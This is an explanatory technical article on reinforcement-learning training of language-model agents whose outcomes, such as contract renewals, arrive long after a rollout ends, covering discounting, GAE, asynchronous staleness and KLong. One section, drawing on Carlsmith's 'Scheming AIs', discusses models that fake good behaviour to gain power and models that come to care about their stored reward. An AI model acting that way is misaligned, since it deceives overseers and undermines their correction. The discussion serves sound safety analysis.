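# Training language-model agents on outcomes that arrive after the training episode ends

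## Why some outcomes arrive too late to train on

A language-model agent is a language model that works through a task by writing text, calling software tools and reading the results. Developers train such agents largely by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts a task, a test or a judge scores the attempt, and training makes the behaviour that earned good scores more likely. This works only if the score is available during training. For programming tasks it usually is, since tests can grade finished code quickly. The outcomes of other work appear months later, when the training run may be over.

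An agent might manage a hundred of a company's customer accounts for one day, answering complaints, offering discounts, and deciding which customers a human should call. The developer wants those customers to renew their contracts, which expire a year later. Customers' satisfaction that evening is a poor guide to whether they will renew. A discount that placates a customer may also teach them to demand another in the spring, and a frank answer about a missing feature may keep a customer for years even if it annoys them at first.

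### Reinforcement learning in outline

The *policy* is the model in training, treated as a rule that gives a probability to each action in each situation. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies the standard terms to language models by treating all the text so far as the situation and the next token (a word or a piece of one) as the action. An email to a customer is then a few hundred actions. A *rollout* is one recorded attempt at the task, from the first action until recording stops. For the accounts agent, it holds a day's messages and tool calls, interleaved with any responses from customers and software.

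A *reward* is a number that the training system attaches to a step of the rollout. The *return* from time $t$ is the sum of the rewards from there on:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for each step of delay. Nearly all language-model training sets it to 1, which makes the return a plain sum of rewards. Typically the reward is also zero at every step but the last, so the return from any point in the rollout equals the final reward, which in the example is the number of renewals.

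A count of 80 is hard to judge without knowing what this policy usually achieves. A *value function*, or critic, is a learned model that predicts the return from a given point in the task. Suppose that at noon, with an angry complaint still unanswered, the policy would go on to get 78 renewals on average. If asking a human to phone the customer raises that average to 81, the *advantage* of that action is +3. In symbols, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, where $V(s)$ is the policy's average return from situation $s$ and $Q(s,a)$ is its average return after taking action $a$ in $s$.

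Training turns advantages into changes to the model through the policy gradient. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give the most common estimator, which for a batch of $N$ recorded actions comes to:

$$g \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat{A}_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the direction in which to change the model's weights $\theta$ to make action $a_i$ more probable in situation $s_i$. Multiplying by the estimated advantage $\hat{A}_i$ sets the size and sign of the change, so an action that did better than the policy's average becomes more probable and one that did worse becomes less probable. The training system averages these changes over the batch and updates the weights. It needs a value for $\hat{A}_i$ to do this, and two algorithms supply that value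 in different ways.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm of the 2017 paper, trains a critic alongside the policy. In the simplest case, an action's advantage is the reward it brought plus the change in the critic's prediction from before the action to after it. In *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) showed how to blend such estimates over shorter and longer stretches of a rollout, and PPO can use this blend. They valued critics because a critic makes it possible to evaluate an action "before the delayed reward arrives". PPO also clips its objective, which typically removes any incentive to move an action's probability more than about 20% from its value when the policy produced the rollout.

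Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, uses no critic. The policy attempts the same task several times (64 times per question in that work), and each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four attempts at the day's accounts led to 84, 84, 76 and 76 renewals, the average would be 80, the standard deviation 4, and the advantages +1, +1, −1 and −1. Every token the policy wrote in an attempt receives that attempt's advantage, whether it was part of a good decision or a bad one. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) describes GRPO and its variants as the dominant algorithms for training agents. Yang and colleagues attribute the popularity of critic-free methods partly to their lower memory use, since PPO's critic is typically a second full-sized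 model.

Their other reason is that a developer can restart a language model from the same prompt as often as they like. This fails for the accounts agent, because nobody can rerun the same day with the same hundred customers. A group of attempts would have to come from a simulation, or from similar accounts divided among several copies of the agent. Even then, the developer would need every copy's renewal results before computing any advantage. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) face a smaller version of this problem in *QwenGyre*, an Alibaba system for training on very long tasks, where one slow attempt holds up its whole group. They avoid recording a missing score as a zero, just as a contract that has not yet come up for renewal is not a lost customer.

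### Three moments

*Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) describes one round of agent training: run several rollouts for each task in a batch, score them, convert the rewards to advantages, take a gradient step, and use the updated policy to generate the next batch of rollouts. Three moments in this loop are easy to confuse because they fall close together in most training.

The rollout ends when recording stops, which for the accounts agent is, say, the close of business on 2 March. The outcome resolves when the result the developer cares about becomes known, in this case on 2 March of the following year. The third moment is the update, when the developer uses that rollout to change the model's weights.

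A rollout can end before the work is finished. In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) train an agent to reproduce research papers, a job that can take more than 12 hours. They stop attempts at a time limit (two hours, for instance) and have a judge model grade the code. The developer can update the agent before or after the outcome is known, but an earlier update needs some other number as the reward.

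*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to forecast public events, and in its system all three moments happen at clearly separate times. At 20:00 each day, the agent searches the web and states its probabilities for events due to resolve the next day, and the system stores the rollouts. At 20:30 the next day, the system looks up what happened, fills in the missing rewards, and then updates the model. The reward comes from the real event, even though the rollout ended about a day earlier.

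### The incentivized episode

Papers on reinforcement learning usually call one attempt at a task an "episode". In *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether training could produce models that fake good behaviour in order to gain power later, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of the word. An *intuitive episode* is a natural-seeming unit, such as a game of chess or a day of account management, at the end of which the developer has decided to give reward. The *incentivized episode* is the span of time after an action that training "actively punishes the model for not optimizing". Carlsmith warns against assuming that training pressures an agent to care only about what happens within the intuitive episode.

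By his test, a consequence of an action falls inside that span if a later update to the model depends on it. In his example, a model acts at time t1, gets gold coins at t5 as a result, and is updated at t6 based on how many it got, so the coins are inside the incentivized episode. A training run from January to July therefore cannot have an incentivized episode longer than six months, because no update in it could respond to anything later. The episode can also be much shorter than the run.

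Suppose two developers record the same rollout on 2 March. The first stores it, waits for the renewals, and updates the model in April of the next year, using the number of renewals as the reward. The renewals come almost a year after the rollout ends, but they are part of the incentivized episode because they affect the update. That episode therefore lasts about thirteen months. A policy that ignored renewals would receive less reward.

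The second developer asks an experienced account manager to read the log and forecast the renewals, then uses the forecast to update the model on 3 March. For this rollout, the incentivized episode ends on 3 March. It includes the customers' replies that day and the manager's reading of the log. It does not include the renewals, even if the training run continues for another two years, unless a later update uses them.

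Arguably, a good enough forecast brings the renewals back inside the episode. Carlsmith considers a case in which a human predicts the coins at t5 perfectly and the developer updates the model at t3 on that prediction. The update would be identical to one that had waited for the coins, and he grants that it would then be plausible to count them as inside the episode. He still restricts the term to ordinary cause and effect. This restriction is useful because it distinguishes a reward determined by the customers from one determined by somebody's forecast of what the customers will do. If the forecaster is imperfect, the two can differ, and the agent's training follows the forecast.

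The episode boundary marks which consequences can affect the training update, not what the model will learn to value. Carlsmith notes that a model trained to collect coins within ten minutes could learn to value coins over all time and score just as well. A commenter criticising his post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, goes further and proposes the name "incentivizing episode", because the definition identifies the source of the training pressure but leaves open what that pressure favours. That seems right, and the example of the two developers does not require the definition to settle what the pressure favours.

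A developer also can't set where an episode ends just by declaring it. Carlsmith discusses a toy problem in which each day is labeled a separate episode and an agent can either take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent. Carlsmith says simple policy-gradient methods learn to take the point. But Krueger and colleagues found in 2020 that Q-learning, an older method that picks actions by their estimated value, sometimes learned to give the points away even though it was designed to ignore later days' rewards. An agent that handled the same accounts every day would constantly face choices like this, because promises it makes one day can lead to complaints the next.

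Filling in rewards late also carries a risk. *Scheming AIs* warns that if developers go back and edit the reward for an old episode, they may inadvertently lengthen the episode, because the model then has a reason to care about the stored reward for as long as anyone can change it.

### Why developers cannot simply wait

The first developer's plan to wait for the renewals and train on them may take too long. Carlsmith considers nearly the same case, a model meant to maximise a company's profit over the next year, and objects that "there isn't enough time" to train it this way. Training would mean letting the model act, waiting a year, rewarding it on the profit, and repeating this many times.

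Wang and colleagues raised the score of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 model on a benchmark of building whole code repositories from 52.5% to 58.5% in only 48 training steps. If each step had to wait a year for its rewards before the next batch of rollouts could begin, the same training would take about 48 years.

A developer could overlap the waiting periods by recording a new batch every day. No reward arrives in the first year, so the model does not change, and all of that year's batches come from the same untrained policy. After that, the developer can update the model daily, but each update uses behaviour from a year earlier. After the second year, the policy that produced that behaviour is about 365 updates out of date. A developer that replaces its models within a year would be receiving rewards for a model it had already retired.

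Training rollouts are far shorter than a year. Those in QwenGyre last hours, span hundreds of exchanges with the environment and process around a million tokens. Earlier in 2026, Liu and colleagues called end-to-end reinforcement learning infeasible on tasks longer than 12 hours, and a year is 730 times that length.

Even if training waited for the outcome, the signal would still be noisy. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) points out that spreading one final score over more decisions does not show which of them mattered, and that an early choice may not have an effect until many turns later. In the renewals case, the agent has no control over most of what happens in the intervening year. Customers change their budgets, competitors cut prices, and the product gets better or worse.

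Carlsmith treats month-long episodes as a serious possibility. For longer horizons, he describes instead rewarding short-term behaviour according to how well it seems to serve the long-term result. He leaves open whether the model would then pursue that result or a good assessment.

Developers have several ways of dealing with the delay, some of which can be combined. These methods differ mainly in whether the reward comes from the renewals themselves.

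| Method | In the renewals example | Real outcome or estimate? |
|---|---|---|
| Longer rollouts | Keep the agent working, and recording, until the contracts come up | Real outcome |
| Rewards added later | Store the day's rollout and fill in its reward a year on | Real outcome |
| Hindsight credit | Once the renewals are in, work out which of the day's actions contributed | Real outcome, with an estimate of each action's share |
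| Learned value function | Stop at the end of the day and let a critic predict the return still to come | Estimate |
| Predicted outcome | Have a separate model, a simulation or a judge forecast the renewals, and reward the forecast | Estimate |
| Milestones | Reward an earlier event, such as a resolved complaint or a customer starting to use a new feature | Real event, but only a stand-in for renewal |

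## Discount factors and effective horizons

With a discount factor of $\gamma$, a reward that arrives $k$ steps after the next reward is multiplied by $\gamma^k$ in the return. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps after the next one counts for 37% of its size, and a reward 1,000 steps after it counts for 0.004%.

### From a discount factor to a horizon

These weights shrink smoothly and never reach zero, so any statement of how far ahead an agent's training looks needs a convention. The usual one adds up the weights. An agent that earned a reward of 1 at every step forever would have a return of $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$, the same as if it had earned $1/(1-\gamma)$ rewards at full weight and nothing afterwards. Multiplying that number of steps by $T$, the time each step takes, gives the *effective horizon*:

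$$H = \frac{T}{1-\gamma}$$

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) uses this formula for OpenAI Five, a system that learned to play a video game with horizons of minutes. A reward one horizon away keeps about 37% of its weight, because $\gamma^{1/(1-\gamma)}$ is close to $1/e$ when $\gamma$ is close to 1. The half-life is the delay at which a reward loses half its weight. Solving $\gamma^k = 1/2$ gives a half-life of $k = \ln 2 / (-\ln \gamma)$ steps, or about $0.69H$.

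*Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023) uses a different convention, setting $\gamma = 1 - 2/(h+1)$ for a horizon of $h$ steps. This makes the horizon for a given $\gamma$ about twice as long as $1/(1-\gamma)$.

Suppose the accounts agent acts every 30 seconds, day and night, and its training should give substantial weight to renewals a year away. The agent takes 1,051,200 steps in that year.

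| $\gamma$ | Effective horizon | Half-life | Weight of a reward a year away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 50 minutes | 34 minutes | about $10^{-4588}$ |
| 0.9999 | 3.5 days | 2.4 days | $2 \times 10^{-46}$ |
| 0.99999 | 35 days | 24 days | 0.003% |
| 0.999999 | 347 days | 241 days | 35% |
| 0.9999999 | 9.5 years | 6.6 years | 90% |

An effective horizon of one year requires $\gamma \approx 0.99999905$, and a half-life of one year requires about 0.99999934. Lowering $\gamma$ only slightly, from 0.999999 to 0.99999, cuts the weight of the renewals by a factor of nearly 13,000.

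A developer may still choose a lower $\gamma$ to reduce noise. Schulman and colleagues' work on advantage estimation takes the undiscounted sum of rewards as the goal and uses $\gamma$ only for this purpose. Ignoring delayed effects makes the estimates steadier, and it adds little error if an action's influence on rewards dies out within about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. Their simulated two-legged robot, which ran in time steps of 0.01 seconds, learned best with $\gamma$ between 0.99 and 0.995, a horizon of one to two seconds. That is probably long enough to learn not to fall over, but it is too short for outcomes like a customer's decision to renew, which depends on things that happened months earlier.

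### Why language-model training sets γ to 1

In a task that never ends, the return can grow without limit unless $\gamma$ is below 1. A language model's rollout always ends, so its return stays finite at $\gamma = 1$, as Yang and colleagues point out in their survey.

Training with a lower $\gamma$ would also favour short answers. When the only reward $R$ comes at the end of an $n$-token answer, the return from the first token is $\gamma^{n-1}R$. At $\gamma = 0.999$, that return is $0.61R$ for a correct answer of 500 tokens and $0.14R$ for an equally correct one of 2,000. *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (Tran, Yao and Yu, 2025) says the standard setting is used to avoid penalising long completions.

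Discounting can help when a developer wants shorter answers. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) multiplied the reward for a correct answer by $\gamma^K$, where $K$ is the number of reasoning tokens. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, this cut the average response of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 218 tokens to 170, while accuracy stayed at 91%.

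They also worked out when such discounting is safe. For $\gamma$ close to 1, a policy that succeeds with probability $p$ and takes $L$ steps on average when it succeeds has an expected return of about

$$p\,\bigl(1 - (1-\gamma)(L-1)\bigr)$$

Accuracy determines which policy ranks higher under this expression, and length matters only when accuracy is equal. With a lower $\gamma$, a less accurate policy can rank higher if its answers are shorter. For example, at $\gamma = 0.9999$, a policy that solves 90% of problems in 1,000 tokens has a higher return than one that solves 80% in 500 tokens (0.81 against 0.76). At $\gamma = 0.999$, the less accurate policy has the higher return (0.49 against 0.33). In tests on a smaller model, Ayoub and colleagues found that lowering $\gamma$ further kept shortening the answers but could reduce accuracy.

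The alternative to discounting is to subtract a small amount from the reward for every token. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that a model may then learn to stop early to limit the penalty, without solving the problem. It recommends discounting instead, but notes that this shortens the agent's decision horizon.

That shortening can change how a model works as well as how much it writes. In experiments with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) gave each type of reward its own discount factor. A low factor worked well for the repetition penalty, which should fall on the repeated words. When the researchers lowered the factor for correctness, the model switched approaches more often and quickly gave up on any that did not seem to lead straight to an answer. An accounts agent with the same habit might drop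 a difficult customer after one unanswered email.

Setting $\gamma$ to 1 makes $H$ infinite in theory, but the discount factor only weights rewards that the training system has. A developer who updates the model the day after the rollout has no renewals to count, whatever the value of $\gamma$.

### Tokens, turns and clock time

The exponent in $\gamma^k$ is the number of steps, and the developer decides what a step is. A step could be a token, a turn (everything the agent writes before the next response from a customer or a tool), or a fixed amount of time.

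If the accounts agent writes 300 tokens in each 30-second turn, it writes about 315 million tokens in a year. A one-year horizon then needs a $\gamma$ of about 0.999999997 per token, or 0.99999905 per turn. Using one value in place of the other would change the horizon by a factor of 300.

The choice also affects which behaviour training favours:

- Discounting per token makes every word costly, including the reasoning that the agent does before it acts.
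- Discounting per turn makes long messages free but puts a price on each additional exchange, so an agent might put six questions into one email.
- Discounting by clock time puts a price on delay itself. A reward that arrives after a time $\Delta$ gets a weight of $e^{-\Delta/H}$, however much or little the agent did in the meantime.

The difference between discounting by clock time and discounting by tokens or turns is clearest when the agent has to wait. If a customer takes two weeks to reply, the wait counts as one turn and no agent tokens, but with a one-year horizon in clock time it reduces the weight of later rewards by about 4%. Likewise, if a developer waits a year for the renewals and attaches them to the last token of the stored rollout, that year adds no discount if the steps are tokens or turns.

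The choice of which tokens to discount matters even within a single answer. Ayoub and colleagues discounted only the reasoning tokens because discounting the whole response lowered accuracy on GSM8K by about 0.5% to 1%. When the whole response was discounted, the model sometimes left out formatting that the automatic checker needed or dropped zeros from the end of long numbers.

### How λ fades a distant reward

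PPO has another parameter, $\lambda$, that can shorten the horizon even when $\gamma$ is 1. It belongs to *generalized advantage estimation* (GAE), the method of blending short-range and long-range advantage estimates. The shortest-range estimate is the critic's one-step error:

$$\delta_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

This relies on the critic for everything after the next step. A longer-range estimate uses $k$ real rewards before turning to the critic:

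$$\hat{A}_t^{(k)} = R_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{k-1}R_{t+k} + \gamma^k V(s_{t+k}) - V(s_t) = \sum_{l=0}^{k-1} \gamma^l \delta_{t+l}$$

The two sides are equal because each intermediate prediction appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so cancels. GAE takes a weighted average of these estimates for every $k$, giving the $k$-step one a weight of $(1-\lambda)\lambda^{k-1}$. The error $\delta_{t+l}$ occurs in every estimate with $k > l$, and the weights of those estimates add up to $\lambda^l$. The average is therefore

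$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{\infty} (\gamma\lambda)^l \, \delta_{t+l}$$

At $\lambda = 0$, the advantage estimate is the one-step error. At $\lambda = 1$, it is the actual return minus the critic's prediction. This second estimate is right on average but includes the noise from everything that happened later.

A reward at the end of the rollout appears only in the last temporal-difference error $\delta$. Its direct contribution to the advantage of a token $n$ steps earlier therefore has weight $(\gamma\lambda)^n$. With $\gamma = 1$ and the common setting $\lambda = 0.95$, the weight over 8,192 tokens is $0.95^{8192} \approx 3 \times 10^{-183}$. With $\lambda = 0.999888$, it is about 0.40.

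The reward can also reach early tokens through the critic. If the critic is accurate, its prediction rises as soon as the agent makes a good decision, and $\delta_t$ includes that increase immediately. Schulman and colleagues therefore point out that setting $\gamma$ below 1 biases the policy gradient however accurate the critic is, while setting $\lambda$ below 1 biases it only if the critic is inaccurate.

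Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics, which requires a long chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before its answer). Ordinary PPO used $\lambda = 0.95$ for both the policy's advantages and the critic's training targets. This was too low for such long outputs, because hardly any of the final reward reached the critic's predictions for early tokens. The model's answers became much shorter, and it scored 5.6% on AIME, an American mathematics competition.

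The researchers then trained the critic with $\lambda = 1$ and varied $\lambda$ for the policy alone. The model scored 34.3% at 0.9, 41.3% at 0.95, 41.9% at 0.99 and 29.4% at 1. The improvement over 5.6% does not come from $\lambda$ alone, because they had also trained the critic in advance to correct a poor starting point. But the four runs differ only in the policy's $\lambda$, and the score was lowest at $\lambda = 1$, where the final reward reaches every token undiminished. Even at 0.99, the reward's direct weight over 8,192 tokens is about $10^{-36}$, so the training signal for the early tokens must have come almost entirely from the critic.

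Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *Le Critique*, tried a value of $\lambda$ much closer to 1. They chose 0.999888 so that the first token of an 8,192-token response would keep about 40% of the final reward. On a collection of reasoning puzzles, a 4-billion-parameter model earned clearly higher rewards with this setting than with $\lambda = 1$, using either of two kinds of critic. They point out that earlier studies had mostly compared $\lambda = 1$ with far lower values, such as 0.95, and skipped this range. The result rests on two training runs per setting, and their main experiments still used $\lambda = 1$.

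Both experiments suggest that some fading helps, but they don't show how much is best. Matching $\lambda$ to the length of the rollout becomes awkward for a year of work. Keeping 40% of a reward over 315 million tokens would require a $\lambda$ of about 0.999999997, which 32-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds to 1.

### When a shorter horizon helps

A long horizon requires predictions about the distant future, and those predictions may be inaccurate. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues showed in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (2015) that an agent with limited data can do better by planning with a lower discount factor than the one that defines its goal.

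In their setting, the agent estimates how its environment behaves from $n$ samples of each action in each situation. It then finds the best policy for that estimated environment using a discount factor $\gamma$, while the true goal has a discount factor $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is now a small chance of failure, the loss compared with the truly best policy is at most

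$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}} - \gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}R_{\max} + \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}}$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of situations and actions, and $|\Pi_\gamma|$ is the number of policies that could be optimal in some environment with the same rewards. The left-hand term is the loss from neglecting late rewards, and it disappears as $\gamma$ approaches $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$. The right-hand term is the loss from errors in the estimated environment. It grows with $\gamma$, partly because errors accumulate over more steps and partly because more policies could be optimal over a longer horizon. At $\gamma = 0$ only the policy that takes the largest immediate reward can be optimal, but near $\gamma = 1$ almost any policy can be, and one may look best because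 of a fluke in the data.

Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 small random environments with $\gamma_{\text{eval}} = 0.99$. The best planning discount factor rose with more data, but on average it stayed well below 0.99 even with their largest datasets. They saw the same pattern with a planner that searched ahead by simulation, where an intermediate search depth always worked best and the best depth increased with the number of simulations.

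These environments had ten situations and two actions each, so the numbers are weak evidence about language models. But the reasoning probably carries over, because a critic also has to learn about the future from limited data and can be badly wrong. In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared a standard PPO critic's predictions with estimates made by letting the model finish the same partial answer many times. When judging whether the chance of success had gone up or down between two points in an answer, the critic was right 50.34% of the time early in training and 45.91% at the end, no better than a coin toss.

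A developer with a critic like that can raise $\lambda$, which puts more weight on real rewards and less on the critic, or lower $\gamma$, which reduces how far ahead the critic has to predict. Raising $\lambda$ helps only if the real rewards arrive in time to use. Lowering $\gamma$ would defeat most of the accounts agent's purpose. With a horizon of 30 days, renewals a year away would count for about 0.0005% of their value, and the agent would learn almost entirely from rewards in the first few months.

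## Running rollouts for hours with asynchronous training

The most direct way to train on a late outcome is to keep the rollout going until the outcome arrives. The reward then comes from the real result, but training slows down. Suppose each rollout lasts 12 hours and training is synchronous. Every update then waits for a full batch of rollouts, and the next batch starts only after the update. Even if scoring and updating took no time, a 30-day month would allow at most 60 updates. The 48 steps that improved Qwen 3.8 in QwenGyre would take 24 days.

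Synchronous training also leaves hardware idle, because every update waits for the slowest rollout in the batch. *APRIL* (2025) reports that generating rollouts takes over 90% of training time and that a few very long responses can stall a whole batch. If 99 rollouts take two hours each and the hundredth takes 12, the machines running them are busy only 17.5% of the time.

### How an asynchronous system works

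Asynchronous training avoids the wait by generating rollouts and updating the model at the same time. Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), which covers a 250-billion-parameter model from a Korean company, describes such a system:

1. Rollout workers run the agent continuously on their own group of processors. For each token, they record which version of the policy wrote it and how probable that version considered it.
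2. Finished rollouts go into a queue.
3. When the queue holds enough of them, a trainer on separate processors takes a batch and updates the model.
4. The trainer sends the new weights to the workers. They pause, load the weights, reprocess the text of their unfinished rollouts and continue from where they stopped.

Several versions of the policy may therefore generate parts of the same rollout. For example, version 40 of the accounts agent might answer complaints in the morning, and version 45 might answer them in the afternoon.

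Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), about a model for writing software, describes the same mid-rollout refresh. Cursor also saves snapshots of each coding environment, so that a crash doesn't destroy hours of work. Snapshots can't fully restore a rollout that involves a hundred customers, because a developer can't return the customers to an earlier state.

Time limits create another bottleneck. KLong (Liu et al.) found that most rollouts hit the limit at the same moment, leaving the judge model with a backlog while the rollout machines sat idle. Its training system therefore starts the next round's rollouts while the judge is still grading, and carries unfinished rollouts over into the following round.

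### Staleness

The *staleness* of a rollout is the number of policy updates between generating it and training on it. If several versions of the policy generated the rollout, each token has its own staleness. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling et al., 2026) separates the updates that happen during generation from those that happen while the finished rollout waits in the queue. With an update every half hour, the first token of a 12-hour rollout is 24 updates old when the rollout ends. Three hours in the queue would make it 30 updates old.

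Stale data slows learning, as OpenAI also found when training OpenAI Five. When Li and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, early progress per update was slower if they allowed older rollouts, and slowest when rollouts could be up to eight updates old. Asynchronous training can still learn faster overall because it makes more updates in the same time. With a better rule for choosing rollouts from the queue, their system matched the accuracy of synchronous training using 47.1% less GPU time.

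Taylor and Taylor (2026), who head the London company General Reasoning, said in their talk *Scaling to Long Horizons* that, in their experience, staleness of up to about eight updates is acceptable. This puts a rough limit on the update rate. If no token may be more than $K$ updates old and a rollout takes time $L$, the trainer can make at most $K$ updates in each period of length $L$, compared with one in synchronous training.

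| Length of rollout | Synchronous updates | Asynchronous updates, staleness up to 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 60 a month | 480 a month |
| 1 week | about 4 a month | about 34 a month |
| 1 year | 1 a year | 8 a year |

An eightfold gain makes 12-hour rollouts practical, but it does little for contracts that come up for renewal in a year.

### Correcting for an older policy

A stale rollout contains actions in the proportions that the old policy chose them. The trainer corrects for this by multiplying each action's contribution to the update by an *importance ratio*:

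$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the policy that took the action and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy in training. Suppose the old policy offered an angry customer a discount 20% of the time and the current one would do so 30% of the time. Each recorded discount then gets a weight of 0.3/0.2, or 1.5, and each recorded decision not to offer one gets a weight of 0.7/0.8, or 0.875. On average, this weighting gives the current policy's proportions, since $\mu \times \pi_\theta/\mu = \pi_\theta$.

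The ratio corrects for the difference in how likely the old and current policies are to choose an action in a recorded situation, but the old policy also influenced which situations came up. The current policy might have calmed the customer in the morning and never faced the decision about a discount. *FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang et al., 2026) notes that multiplying the ratios of all the earlier tokens would correct for this too, but the product can vary enormously. A thousand ratios of 1.01 multiply to about 21,000, and a thousand of 0.99 to about 0.00004.

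They keep the single-token ratio and show that the remaining error in the estimated return is at most

$$A_{\max}\, T^2\, \bar{\kappa}$$

where $A_{\max}$ is a limit on the size of the advantages, $T$ is the number of tokens and $\bar{\kappa}$ measures how far apart the two policies are on an average token. If that distance stays the same, doubling the length of a rollout quadruples the bound. The actual error may be much smaller, but the formula gives a reason to doubt that a staleness of eight is as safe for a million tokens as for ten thousand.

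Too much staleness can ruin a training run even on ordinary mathematics problems. In *Stale but Stable*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model and sent new weights to the rollout workers either after every update or after every eight. The model's benchmark score stayed near 0.30 when the workers got new weights after every update, but when they got them after every eight, it peaked near 0.34 and then fell to about 0.14 by step 449.

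Their remedy is to tighten PPO's clipping for roughly the tenth of the batch where the old and current policies disagree most. There, they reduce the usual 20% allowance to less than 10%, but only for changes that would widen the disagreement. The best version scored 34.8% on the 2024 AIME with infrequent refreshes, close to the 35.8% it reached with frequent ones. Much of that stability may come from *routing replay*, a separate measure that makes the trainer send each token through the same parts of the network that the rollout worker used. With replay but without the new clipping, the score was 33.1%, which is 1.7 points lower, or about half a problem on the 30-problem test.

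To limit stale data, FlashREINFORCE discards an entire rollout if the current policy's probabilities for its tokens have drifted too far, on average, from those of the policy that generated it. Removing only the worst tokens would leave others that still depend on context from the older policy. Hu and colleagues ran this method without a collapse for 6,000 updates on a 1.5-billion-parameter model at a staleness of about four, and for 1,450 updates on a 30-billion-parameter model at about eight. When they removed individual tokens instead, training collapsed near update 1,200. With no such check, accuracy stopped improving after about 4,000 updates, so a trial of a few hundred updates would have missed both problems.

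The method also needs only one attempt at each task, which is all the accounts agent gets. It calculates an attempt's advantage by subtracting the average reward of the whole batch from the attempt's reward, so an agent with unusually loyal customers will look good even if it works badly. That adds noise, but in a controlled comparison on mathematics, the method's accuracy was within 0.5 points of the accuracy of a method that compares several attempts at the same problem. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* describes a single-attempt method used on a much larger scale, which helped train GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters.

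### Short rollouts finish first

At the start of asynchronous training, short rollouts reach the queue before long ones. If the trainer takes them in order of arrival, its first batches will contain too many short rollouts. If those happen to earn higher or lower rewards, the model may learn to change the length of its rollouts because of this sampling bias. To avoid this, Upstage generates several batches' worth of rollouts before the first update. It then sorts the queue by length, divides it into bins and takes one rollout from each bin, starting with the stalest.

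A limit on staleness can also skew the data. Hard problems tend to produce long rollouts, which are the most likely to exceed the limit, so discarding those rollouts leaves mostly easy problems. Li and colleagues reduce this bias by checking how much the policy's probabilities for the early part of a rollout have changed. If they have changed little, the updates made during generation count less toward the limit.

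Upstage keeps a long rollout if enough of its tokens are recent, but leaves the stale opening out of the update. This saves data that took a long time to generate, but it is a problem for delayed outcomes. The opening decisions in the longest rollouts get no direct training, even though they have had the most time to affect the result. If the accounts agent promises a refund in the first hour and the customer leaves over it in the tenth, training might adjust all the agent's later decisions without adjusting its decision to promise the refund.

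### KLong: training on 12-hour tasks

Liu and colleagues used hours-long rollouts to train KLong, a 106-billion-parameter model. They trained it mainly for PaperBench, a benchmark that tests how well agents reproduce machine-learning papers. A full attempt produces more text than fits in the model's *context window*, the maximum amount it can process at once.

The researchers began with supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate recorded examples. An automated system collected papers and wrote grading rubrics for them, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet supplied thousands of long attempts for the model to imitate. To fit these into the context window, they split each attempt into overlapping pieces. Each piece starts with the task instructions and the steps in which Claude read the paper, followed by one stretch of the later work.

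The researchers then used reinforcement learning, raising the time limit from two hours to four and then six. They split these rollouts in the same way. An open model, gpt-oss-120b, graded the code against a rubric to produce the reward. Each piece's advantage was its reward minus the average reward of all pieces from all attempts at that paper.

| Stage of training | Average PaperBench score |
|---|---|
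| General supervised training | 38.63 |
| Adding imitation of split attempts | 55.92 |
| Adding reinforcement learning, 2-hour limit | 57.29 |
| Extending the limit to 4 hours | 58.65 |
| Extending the limit to 6 hours | 62.59 |

Imitation added 17.29 points, or 72% of the total gain, and reinforcement learning added 6.67. Imitation also taught the model to keep working for longer, raising the average attempt from 115 turns and 1.5 hours to 733 turns and 8.9 hours. The last of the three reinforcement learning stages gave the largest improvement, which is consistent with longer rollouts helping. But the stages ran one after another, so the six-hour model had also received more training. The test also had only 20 papers, so differences of a point or two may be noise.

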